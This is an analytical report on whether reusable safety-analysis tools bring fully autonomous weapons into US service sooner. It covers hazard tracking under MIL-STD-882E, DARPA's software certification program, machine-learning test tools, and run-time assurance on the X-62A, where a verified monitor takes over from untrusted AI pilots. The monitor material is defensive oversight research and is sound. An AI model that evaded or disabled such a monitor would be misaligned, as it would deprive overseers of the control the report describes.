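# Safety tools and the speed of fielding fully autonomous weapons

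## Assurance, fielding and the two arguments

A fully autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Before a military issues one to its troops, someone has to show that it is safe and does its job. Engineers call this work assurance. It includes hazard studies, simulation, range trials, reviews by officials and lawyers, and the written argument that ties the evidence together.

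Some of this work takes less effort when engineers can reuse software, models and templates on the next system. One view is that such tools therefore bring fully autonomous weapons into service sooner. The opposing view is that assurance keeps unready weapons away from troops and civilians, and that better tools make it more effective. The United States is a good place to test the two views because its Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has a written policy on autonomous weapons and publishes a fair amount of its testing guidance.

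### Choosing a target and steering a vehicle

The definition above follows the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and depends on who selects the target. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that flies itself for an hour towards a ship that an officer chose is semi-autonomous. A truck that finds its own way across rough ground is not a weapon. Adding a machine gun that a soldier aims and fires by remote control makes the truck a weapon, but not a fully autonomous one.

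The distinction matters when someone offers evidence about self-driving vehicles as evidence about autonomous weapons. A tool that helps to show that a robot truck will not run over the infantry beside it may do nothing to show whether a gun can tell a soldier from a farmer.

Autonomy is also different from artificial intelligence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one way to carry it out. Hand-written rules are another. For decades, US forces have had weapons that use lethal force on their own. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, names the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, and a land-based system that defends against rockets and mortar shells. Because such weapons already exist, "sooner" must mean sooner fielding of weapons with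 wider tasks, in places less orderly than the sky around a warship.

### From hazard analysis to fielding

The whole US process addresses two questions, whether the weapon is safe and whether it works. A gun that never fires, for example, is safe but doesn't work. Engineers divide the second question into verification, which checks whether the system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. Autonomy makes all of this more demanding, because with a conventional weapon a trained operator catches some of the design's mistakes. When the operator is no longer in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

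Hazard analysis comes first, early in the weapon's design. Engineers identify the ways the system could cause harm and record the causes and safeguards for each. A hypothetical entry for an armed robot might say that it could fire on a friendly patrol because its position reports are several minutes old, and that the safeguard is to lock the gun when the reports go stale. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) refers programs to a military standard, MIL-STD-882E, for the procedure and adds precautions for unmanned systems. A program may skip one of those precautions, but it should record an engineering reason. An official known as the risk acceptance authority should then review and approve the resulting risk, and can delay the project by refusing to sign.

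Safety and legal reviews begin well before the weapon exists. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel then working as an autonomy analyst for the Joint Staff, described the procedure as it stood in 2017. The organisation that wanted a weapon first had to judge whether the benefit justified the risk. Any munition that more than one service might use in joint operations then needed a joint weapons safety review. Initial safety assurance was supposed to be complete before engineering and manufacturing development, the phase that prepares a design for production. Each program also had numerical performance thresholds, some of them for safety. If a weapon missed a safety threshold, the requirement behind it could lose its official validation, and the program could face a fresh evaluation. Department lawyers also had to review the intended purchase. Because purchases must comply with the law of armed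 conflict, an adverse opinion should stop the purchase.

Developmental testers look for faults during design and check the system against its specifications. Some work for contractors and others on government teams. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the department's general instruction on testing requires them to give engineers and decision-makers knowledge for managing risk. They have no veto, so a bad result stops a weapon only when a program manager, or an official who decides whether the program enters its next phase, acts on it.

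Operational testing puts the weapon in the hands of typical users under realistic combat conditions. It reveals faults that no specification mentioned, because soldiers use equipment in ways its designers did not foresee. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can delay autonomous weapons to some extent by ordering further tests when a later software change gives a weapon a new mode of behaviour. Otherwise, the findings go to the people who decide whether to field the weapon.

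A fully autonomous weapon outside the directive's exemptions needs two further approvals. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding, which means giving it to operational units. Any of these officials can withhold approval.

Production, delivery and training come next. At this stage, the troops a weapon is meant for can still keep it out of use, even if it has been approved. Hall points out that they will not use an autonomous weapon unless they trust it to do what it should, when it should.

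The people who do the testing may soon change. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, a plan for a new military command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, while the services would still spend most of the purchasing money. The unmanned systems office would also shape investment in these weapons and prototype a faster way of buying them. This would give one office both an interest in speed and a duty to find faults, although it would also put testers closer to the engineers who can fix them.

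### The arguments as premises

The acceleration argument has three premises:

1. A military does not field a fully autonomous weapon until it has a certain amount of assurance.
2. A reusable toolset cuts the time or money that this assurance takes.
3. Assurance is among the things that set the date of fielding, so that less of it to do means an earlier date.

Therefore reusable safety-analysis toolsets bring fully autonomous weapons into service sooner.

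The constraint argument starts from faults:

1. Some weapons that look ready have faults that would kill the wrong people or lose the fight.
2. Assurance work exposes some of those faults, or shows that nobody yet has the evidence to rule them out.
3. Officials act on this, by sending the weapon back or by withholding permission until the evidence exists.

Therefore assurance keeps unready weapons out of service, and a military that does less of it will field more of them.

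The two conclusions are compatible. The first concerns when a weapon is fielded, compared with a world where the same assurance costs more. The second concerns which weapons are fielded, compared with a world with less assurance. A good tool could speed up the fielding of a sound weapon by half a year and delay a defective one by two years.

Safety tools could speed fielding in three ways. Most simply, they can shorten the work, because an engineer who starts from an existing hazard list or simulation finishes sooner. They can also permit trials that were previously too dangerous. With run-time assurance, a trusted monitor takes over from an untrusted controller that is about to cross a safety limit, so a test team can fly software it would otherwise have kept on the ground. Finally, tools can make approval easier to obtain, because an official who has already accepted a method or a body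 of test results has fewer points to dispute the second time.

The Pentagon is now relying on this last route for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 under which a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When another part of the government has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, approvers must use the existing paperwork. Not every counter-drone system is a weapon, let alone an autonomous one, but the order makes policy of the acceleration argument that reusing safety evidence gets weapons fielded earlier.

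The weak point of the second premise is how far evidence from one program applies to another. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series that dealt mostly with civil uses, concluded that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, meaning the surroundings, the assumptions and the expected threats. US rules similarly require the department to accredit each simulation for a specific intended use, and test tools that support a purchasing decision need their own verification, validation and accreditation. A program that will fight in a city therefore can't use a simulation of desert driving without further work. Standard templates do make the documentation easier to reuse, so the saving is probably real, but it is likely to be smaller than the word "reusable" suggests. It is likely to be smallest for target selection, where the context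 changes most from one weapon to the next.

Topcu and colleagues give the third premise limited support. They write that a lack of assurance lengthens development and can delay adoption on a large scale, and they warn that too strong a requirement may stifle innovation. But this is expert judgement, not measurement, and much of it concerns settings where a regulator can refuse to approve a system or an insurer can refuse to cover it. They also write that when assurance is missing, people accept new and often unjustified risks, which counts against the premise because it means the system is fielded anyway.

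If a military will field a weapon with or without the evidence, a safety tool makes the weapon somewhat safer but does not change the date it is fielded. But assurance does not constrain fielding in that case, so the constraint argument fails at its third premise. Both arguments hold only if the military waits for the evidence. Whether it waits depends on the rules, the urgency of the war and who can grant a waiver, and this can change within a year.

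On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rapid update would pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked what the department would do to limit the danger if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. This is the constraint argument, and it depends on the assumption that the existing procedure holds weapons back. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive or to which weapons, so outsiders have little evidence with which to check that assumption.

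### Development, approval and fielding run on separate clocks

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "speed" for three different things. Development speed is how fast engineers turn an idea into a working system. Approval speed is how fast officials decide once they have the evidence. Fielding speed is how fast units get weapons they can use. Reprogramming an aircraft overnight is evidence of development speed, and the rule in Hegseth's September order that counter-drone weapons should get their legal review within ten days concerns approval speed, but neither is enough to determine when a battalion will have the weapon.

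The Pentagon's recent documents make the same distinction. Under that order, buying, testing or delivering a counter-drone system counts as success only once operators can use it lawfully and safely, which takes trained people and permissions as well as hardware. The two officials who lead Project Agincourt wrote in October 2026 that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

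One stage of the work can also speed up while another does not. The department's software policy of September 2026, summarised in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, makes reuse of existing code the default to speed up delivery. But a human must still review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Programmers may produce such changes in minutes, but this does not shorten the wait for a reviewer.

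Even within a single project, a tool that saves engineers' time brings fielding forward only if it shortens the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a weapon takes 48 months from start to fielding, with 36 months of other tasks followed by 12 months of assurance that cannot overlap with them. A tool that halves the assurance time saves 6 months, and the project finishes in month 42. If the same 12 months of assurance instead run alongside a slower job, such as building the production line, the tool still saves 6 months of engineers' time, but the project finishes in month 48 as before.

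Most real projects fall somewhere between. Let the chain that includes assurance take 48 months and the next-longest chain, say the factory, take 45. Halving the assurance cuts the first chain to 42 months, but the factory is not ready until month 45, so the tool has bought 3 months and not 6. In general:

months gained = the smaller of (months the tool saves on the critical path) and (the gap between the longest chain and the next-longest)

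The department wants testing to overlap more with design, whereas previously each kind of test waited for the one before. This could either reduce or increase the effect of safety tools on the speed of fielding. If assurance runs in parallel with other work, it is no longer on the critical path, and a tool saves money without bringing the fielding date forward. But if engineers test every new version before they start on the next, assurance is part of each cycle, and a small time saving is repeated with every version.

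The arithmetic so far assumes that the assurance finds no faults. In the first case, the tool brings the finish forward to month 42. If the faster analysis reveals a fault that takes 8 months to repair, the weapon arrives in month 50 instead. If the slower analysis would have missed that fault, the weapon would have arrived two months earlier without the tool, in month 48, but with the fault still in it.

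## Reusable safety-analysis tools for Army robotic vehicles and military software

How many months a real tool saves depends on how much of the assurance work engineers can reuse from one system to the next. In the United States, much of that work follows MIL-STD-882E, the military standard for system safety. Companies and Pentagon offices have tried to make parts of this work reusable for robotic vehicles, ordinary software and machine-learning models. Their accounts describe fairly well what can be reused but contain much less information about how much time this saves.

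### Hazard records under MIL-STD-882E

The standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to one. A program records each hazard's causes and safeguards, rates its risk, and checks that the safeguards work. The risk acceptance authority must accept any remaining risk before the program exposes anyone to it. The program office maintains the record for as long as the system is in service.

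Each rating combines a severity with a probability. "Catastrophic" covers anything that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. The probability levels run from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and then to "eliminated". A catastrophic hazard is a High risk if it is frequent and still a Medium risk if it is improbable. It counts as eliminated only if the design removes it, which training and warning labels cannot do.

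Programs keep all this in a hazard tracking system. For the earlier example of an armed robot that fires on a friendly patrol because its position reports are out of date, engineers would also enter the risk before any safeguard, the risk they expect once the gun locks when reports are out of date, the test that showed the lock working, and the official's acceptance of the remaining risk. The government receives broad rights to use this data, so later programs can legally use an earlier program's records. The standard also calls for engineers to use lessons from older and similar systems when they look for hazards.

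A system may need several risk acceptances, because its risk depends on its configuration at the time. The risk differs between a field trial with a driver aboard, a trial without one, and fielding. Any tool that makes the records quicker to update therefore saves time with each new acceptance.

The standard treats software separately. According to the standard, engineers cannot use historical data to estimate how often a software function will fail, because most software is specific to its application. How much analysis and testing the program should do depends instead on how bad a failure could be and how much control the software has.

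MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 define "autonomous" differently. Under the standard, software is autonomous if nothing can reliably catch its mistakes in time. The directive's definition depends on who selects the target. A weapon that picks its own targets could therefore be fully autonomous under the directive while its software is only "semi-autonomous" under the standard, provided an independent safety mechanism has time to stop it.

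Suppose software aims a gun, a soldier must complete the command to fire, and independent back-ups cover each known fault. Because a mistake could kill, the weapons program should analyse the software's requirements, architecture and design, and test it in depth for safety. If the program then removes the soldier and nothing else can intervene, it should also analyse the code. Removing the soldier therefore adds assurance work, so a tool that lowers the cost of this work is more valuable for fully autonomous weapons than for others.

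But a program can skip the extra work. It then records the software's contribution as a High risk, and the program manager decides whether to pay for the missing analysis or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A user representative has to agree before an official accepts it. The standard guarantees that an official signs off, but the signature may take the place of the evidence. This weakens the first premise of the acceleration argument, that a military waits for a certain amount of assurance.

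A later amendment brought the standard closer to addressing whom a weapon hits. The change, dated 27 September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm and listed civilian-harm requirements among those a program may have to meet (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The Pentagon plan behind the change called for safety reviews to cover features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch.

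Hales also reports that the working group looked for a civilian standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. The group chose one of 31 candidates for full evaluation, then rejected it, partly because it had weak criteria for hazard tracking and did not require approval before people face the risk. Commercial safety software had much the same gap.

### Replacing a safety driver

Fratrik explains in *Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE) for Iterative MIL-STD-882E Autonomous Ground Vehicle Safety Programs* that the leading commercial tool had ready-made record types for car and medical-device standards but none for MIL-STD-882E hazard analysis or tracking. An engineer at Northrop Grumman showed in 2019 that MIL-STD-882E records could work, but without the detailed links that tracking needs. Edge Case Defense, a safety-engineering company, set out in 2023 to fill this gap.

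Model-based systems engineering means keeping the description of a system in one linked computer model instead of in separate documents. Edge Case Defense's version works in roughly this order:

1. Engineers start from a library of record types for hazards, causes, mishaps, safeguards and safety procedures, arranged by the numbered tasks in MIL-STD-882E.
2. They fill in records for a particular vehicle and link each hazard to its causes and safeguards, to the requirements and design features that are supposed to control it, and to the tests that check them.
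3. When the design changes, they update the affected record once. The change then appears in every linked analysis, and the engineers review those.
4. When something goes wrong in service, they link the event to its hazard and find the analyses that need another look.

An engineer using spreadsheets would have to find the affected entries by hand. Fratrik says the spreadsheets often have hundreds or even thousands of lines.

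Ground robots make this harder because their safeguards change as the technology matures. A vehicle may start with a safety driver, then run with no one on board while an observer holds an emergency stop. Later it may stop itself when it detects an obstacle, and finally steer around obstacles without stopping. Sometimes a program uses different safeguards at different events in the same period.

Fratrik's own example follows one such change. An early hazard analysis of a self-driving vehicle lists four safeguards:

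- a feature that disables computer control while a person drives;
- an emergency stop button for the safety driver;
- a mechanism to ensure that the vehicle's controls reliably carry out commands;
- dependable detection of objects and events, with a suitable response.

The developers finish only the first two safeguards in the first round of work, so the vehicle still needs its driver. In the next round, they want the third and fourth safeguards to replace the driver. The model lets them find every hazard analysis linked to the emergency stop and check whether the new safeguards are good enough for each one.

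The hazards in this table are invented to show how such a review might go.

| Hazard that relied on the stop | Proposed replacement | What the engineers would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle drives towards a soldier on foot | Object detection and response | Does it detect a soldier lying in long grass? |
| The throttle sticks open | Reliable control mechanism | Does it cut the power if the throttle itself has failed? |
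| The vehicle leaves the test area after a false position fix | None | Should the driver stay, or can another safeguard do this job? |

A tracing tool can help a team remove a human driver safely. A driver with a stop button protects against many hazards at once, including some that nobody listed when adding the driver. Without links between its records, the team has to reread all of them before removing the driver or risk missing a hazard. Tracing reduces that work and makes the removal easier to defend to an official.

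The tool also identifies rows like the third one, where the driver was the only protection. Its effect then depends on the risk acceptance authority. The driver stays in the vehicle if the authority refuses to sign while that row is open, but if the authority signs anyway, the tool has only made the gap visible.

The example is about driving, but the same kind of model could list every hazard that depends on a soldier's decision to fire. Replacing that soldier with a machine would then require evidence that the machine can recognise civilians, prisoners and friendly troops in battle conditions, which tracing through a database does not provide.

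Fratrik acknowledges that the work was at an early stage and used example systems, although the company had begun to apply it to complex real ones. Fratrik also says costs rise at first, because a program has to train people and build the model before it saves anything. The company saw no clear improvement for fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and thought a dedicated tool might work as well. The presentation contains no measurement of time saved. Its main finding, that linked records make hazards easier to trace than Excel does, is believable, but it comes from a company that is paid to do this work.

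The model's designers built it for reuse across projects. They kept the library of record types separate from the hazard records that engineers produce with it, and kept both separate from the model of the vehicle. A new project can therefore reuse the library, but it still has to write its own hazard records.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army tried something similar with Ricardo Defense, an engineering company, on its Robotic Combat Vehicle, which was meant to carry weapons. The manufacturing consortium NCMS described the first phase as a pilot to prove that new methods of safety analysis and model-based engineering were feasible. The team would use the combat vehicle as the test case for integrating a self-driving vehicle's hardware and software. NCMS said the methods could be applied to other commercial and military autonomous systems, and listed faster integration of new hardware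 and software among the benefits.

NCMS reported that in a second phase the partners would assess the safety of stand-in prototypes during a major demonstration and develop better tools for finding hazards. The promised benefits were the same as in the first phase. Neither project summary includes integration times from before or after the work, or names a second system that reused the methods, so the summaries don't show that either benefit was achieved.

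The vehicle would not have been a fully autonomous weapon at first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), soldiers riding in other vehicles were to control it. The Army hoped that better navigation and AI might eventually let one soldier control several vehicles, or let the vehicles operate more autonomously. It planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2027 and equip the first unit in 2028.

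The driving software fell behind. After a test of off-road autonomy in June 2024, an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think". The Army's own autonomy software also had development problems, and officials conceded that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited missions. Companies complained that the Army was assembling the vehicle piece by piece without explaining how the parts would fit together.

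In May 2025 the Army stopped developing the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV). The Congressional Research Service thought the Army was moving to something cheaper rather than giving up on such vehicles, but Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reports that two senior officials confirmed a cancellation. According to the explanation quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Army did not want to commit to one supplier at almost $3 million a vehicle.

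Slow safety analysis is not among the reported reasons the program ended. Integration was a real difficulty, so a method that shortened it might have helped, but it could not have made the vehicle cheap or able to cross rough ground. Faster hazard analysis would soon have stopped shortening the schedule, because the next-longest chain of tasks would have become the critical path, and the program ended before anyone could field the vehicle.

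The Army has since started again with other ground robots. Defense Daily's *GM Defense Unveils New UGV* (2026) describes new efforts to prototype vehicles for resupply, breaching obstacles and multiple missions. Reusable hazard libraries have a fair chance of being useful here, since these vehicles can injure people nearby in many of the same ways. But using the libraries on a supply truck brings a fully autonomous weapon closer to fielding only if a weapon later uses the same driving software and safety records.

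A robotic vehicle can drive itself while a person still decides when it fires. In an exercise by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, four ground robots drove themselves cross-country, searched for simulated enemies and detected targets on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that a human operator had to approve every engagement. The robots were therefore semi-autonomous weapons, even after years of progress in mobility. Testers considered the vehicles ready for other missions such as supply.

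### DARPA's attempt to certify software in pieces

For software in general, DARPA has gone further towards automating the review itself, through a program called ARCOS. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* defines certification as determining that a software system's risk is acceptable. Human evaluators do this now, and DARPA says the volume of evidence can overwhelm them, making some evaluations too slow and others superficial. Requirements can also be vague, and two evaluators may read them differently.

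The other obstacle is that evaluators must currently re-examine a component in every system that uses it. Richards, the program's manager, explained that certifying a subsystem for one system or platform does not certify it for all (DARPA, 2019). ARCOS set out to find a sound way to evaluate components separately and combine the results, which would spread the effort over every system that uses the component.

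The possible saving is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Let a full evaluation of a component take *c* months of work, let *n* systems use it, and let the check that it fits each new system take *i* months. Then:

work under current practice = *n* × *c*

work with reuse = *c* + *n* × *i*

Evaluating five systems separately, at six months each, takes 30 months. Reusing one six-month evaluation and adding a two-month check for each system takes 16. If each check takes five months because the new setting differs so much from the old one, reuse takes 31 months, slightly longer than starting afresh. A two-month check is probably realistic for a routine that encrypts messages, but software that recognises targets is likely to need closer to five.

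Part of the plan was to let computers assemble and assess assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion, and a safety case is one whose conclusion is that a system is safe for a stated use. The main claim in a safety case for a robot truck might be that the truck stops before it hits a person. Test results would support narrower claims that the sensors detect the person, the software signals a stop in time and the brakes work, and these would together support the main claim. If the case is written in a language that a computer can process, software can check it for claims without evidence or for outdated evidence.

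A template keeps the claims and leaves the results blank. It saves the writer from working out the argument again and helps a reviewer who already knows the layout. But a filled-in template looks like a finished argument, even when it lacks a claim it needs. If the truck later carries a gun, someone has to notice that the template contains no claim about what the gun may shoot.

Formal proof has a similar limit. DARPA wanted to use mathematical methods that can show software is correct, which in practice means that it meets its specification. A proof that a weapon never fires outside a marked zone is valuable, but it cannot establish that the people inside the zone are combatants. In testing terms, formal proof helps greatly with verification but little with validation.

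GE (2022), announcing that it would lead a $10.5 million project under ARCOS, said that recertifying modest code changes can take a year and cost $5 million. Those figures are a contractor's estimates of the problem it was paid to solve, and they describe the process before ARCOS. Neither DARPA's account of the program nor Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* reports a measured reduction. The Vanderbilt piece announces a public website where engineers can get the program's tools, so someone could measure the saving on a real certification.

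In C4ISRNET's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (2024), a DARPA official named Bishop called the approval process "very laborious" but said there was good reason for it, because the steps had improved quality in the past. If he is right, an automated reviewer should be judged by whether it finds the faults that those steps used to find. It might find more, since fatigue does not affect a program. A faster review that finds fewer faults would bring software into service sooner by weakening the assurance.

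### Shared tests for machine-learning models

Analysing code is of limited help with a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data. Testers have to run it on examples and examine the outputs. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) therefore supports a set of shared tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* describes them as products for testing models and for making AI test software reproducible, traceable and mature.

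The tools are a response to duplicated work. Kitware, a contractor on the program, says in *CDAO JATIC* that Pentagon programs had been building their own test software, with little guarantee that any of it would work together. *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation*, by Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues and also funded by the CDAO, similarly says that plenty of tools exist but are hard to integrate.

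Kitware contributes two toolkits for models that process images. One produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer. If a model correctly labels a tank but the map highlights the mud behind it, the tester has reason to distrust the answer. The other toolkit alters pictures in the ways a particular sensor might, to test how well the model performs on them.

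In a typical robustness test, the tester runs a model on a set of labelled pictures and records its score, then alters the pictures a little at a time and scores the model again at each step. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how a standard interface lets testers combine the alterations with a separate tool that measures performance. Another team can then repeat the test on another model without rewriting the connecting software. This probably saves programmers a good deal of tedious work, although neither CDAO's page nor Kitware's account includes a measured time saving.

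It also covers only tests of the model itself, the first of four levels of testing in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). The others are tests of the system around the model, tests of how people work with that system, and operational tests against realistic adversaries. A targeting weapon would need all four, because a model can score well on altered pictures and still fail in a vehicle whose camera shakes, or with an operator who misunderstands its display.

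Results for a single model also go out of date. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) warns that performance will fall as the data a system receives in service drifts away from its training data, and that adversaries will adapt to its weaknesses. An enemy who learns that a model recognises tanks by their barrels can hide the barrels, making earlier test scores unreliable even though the test software still works.

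The Pentagon was still looking for shared testing infrastructure in 2026. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Military Times, 2026) reports a request for a system that could continuously assess new models as developers release them, using measures specific to each mission. Continuous testing is the right approach because test results become outdated, and a shared system would make each repeat test cheaper. People who know each mission would still have to define its measures.

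### What carries over, and the 3,000 trials

The reusable parts of all these efforts are mostly tools and methods for producing and organising evidence. The evidence is specific to a particular weapon, software version and setting unless someone shows that it applies elsewhere.

| Kind of work | Carries over to another system | Needs fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Record types, links, and old hazard lists as prompts | Risk ratings, proof that safeguards work, official acceptance |
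| Software certification | Analysis tools, and findings about a component under stated conditions | Proof that the new system meets those conditions |
| Machine-learning tests | Ways of altering pictures, scoring software, interfaces | Suitable pictures and the new model's scores |
| Safety cases | The layout and the general claims | Test results, and claims about new hazards |

Old evidence can help guide new tests. If several robots have misjudged the depth of water, engineers know to test the next one at a ford. But MIL-STD-882E tells programs to reassess how much control old software has when they add it to a larger group of connected systems, because a function that was harmless alone may contribute to an accident there.

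Test methods rely on assumptions about the system being tested, so a tool can run without error on a new weapon and still produce a result that means little. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies eight such assumptions from 240 testing practices and maps how the properties of agentic AI can violate them. Agentic systems pursue goals over several steps with some independence. A method that relies on a system behaving tomorrow as it did today, for instance, would mislead a tester whose system keeps learning.

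Simple statistics show how much fresh evidence a strong claim can require. Suppose a program wants to claim that a weapon engages the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the program needs enough trials that a weapon with that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (0.999)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05 gives a minimum of 2,995 trials, all without a failure. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

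At ten full engagements a day, 3,000 trials would take 300 days on the range. A single failure would raise the number of trials required to roughly 4,750. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, which is not feasible with live firing.

A good tool can set up the trials faster, score them automatically and keep the records in order. It may raise the rate of testing from ten engagements a day to thirty and cut the time from 300 days to 100, but the trials still require 3,000 engagements. They must also resemble the way soldiers will use the weapon. If the developers retrain the model that selects targets, they need a reason to believe that the earlier successes still count.

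Engineers can run trials in simulation, where a computer can complete 3,000 engagements overnight, but the results depend on how realistic the simulator is. If its civilians always walk upright in daylight, thousands more runs only measure the weapon's performance against upright civilians in daylight. Engineers can also count trials of an earlier weapon towards the total if they have good grounds to expect the same failure rate from the new one. That expectation is usually in doubt when the new weapon has to select targets in a new place.

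Some programs will never attempt such a claim. MIL-STD-882E bases its software requirements on the work done rather than on a measured failure rate, so a program can complete all the required analysis and safety testing with far fewer than 3,000 representative engagements. Reusable tools can make that route much faster. They save the most time where officials accept completed analysis as sufficient, and far less where officials require thousands of successful trials in the environment where the weapon will be used.

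## The X-62A: a safety layer that let AI pilots be reflown within hours

None of the tools for hazard records or software certification had a measured time saving. The evidence is better for run-time assurance, which sets a trusted monitor over an untrusted controller, because it has been used in flight. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses a form of it on the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Since December 2022, AI programs that the test teams call agents have flown this aircraft in mock air combat. An official involved in the first flights credited the aircraft's safety equipment with speeding up the work.

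### A monitor, a limit and a fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g). The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but the same principle applies when a neural network is flying, because the monitor tracks where the aircraft is heading, regardless of who or what is steering it.

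A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, issues a command such as a steep turn to the left.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, and calculates whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep it within fixed limits.
3. If so, the command passes through unchanged. If not, a switching rule cuts off the primary controller.
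4. A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, flies the aircraft to a safe condition such as level flight.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer brake in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, meaning every state that currently breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, meaning the states from which a controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

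For a minimum height, a simplified calculation shows how much smaller the safe set is. Let an aircraft descend at speed *v*, let the backup take *t* seconds to respond, and let it then accelerate the aircraft upwards at a constant rate *a*. The height lost before the descent stops is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

If the aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second and recovers after a half-second delay with an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, it loses 100 metres during the delay and 500 during the recovery. The monitor must therefore act at least 600 metres above the minimum height. At a descent rate of 100 metres per second, 175 metres is enough.

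The formula does not depend on why the agent dived, so the 600 metres still hold if engineers retrain the agent overnight or replace it with a rival company's. Certifying the monitor can therefore replace certifying every new version of the controller. Hobbs and colleagues explain that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the work when the controller changes.

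Certifying the agent directly would be far harder. Civil aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flying alone would take some three billion hours without a failure, and the count would restart each time the agent was retrained. Engineers of ordinary aircraft avoid this by analysing the design, but little of a neural network can be analysed that way.

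The guarantee covers only the limits that someone wrote down, and it fails if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the monitor's mathematical model. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems says that run-time assurance should shorten test cycles and that several programs could reuse the same system. But it also says that the safety boundary is difficult to define and that the monitor needs verification of its own. The tool therefore shifts work from every version of the agent to one large effort at the start.

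### Two hundred limits from the 1990s

The Test Pilot School had already done much of that work on the X-62A. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and were first proven in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The 2022 upgrade that prepared the X-62A for machine learning added computing power but did not change the trips.

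Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that recovery could be "disconcerting", because at first things still seem to be going wrong. He called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the school classed every flight test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

Without an independent safety layer, someone would have had to judge each new agent fit to fly a jet with people in it, which the Air Force had not been willing to do. Machine learning had historically been prohibited in such flights because of the high risk and lack of independent control, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety trips saved paperwork and, together with the safety pilot, allowed trials that the Air Force would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

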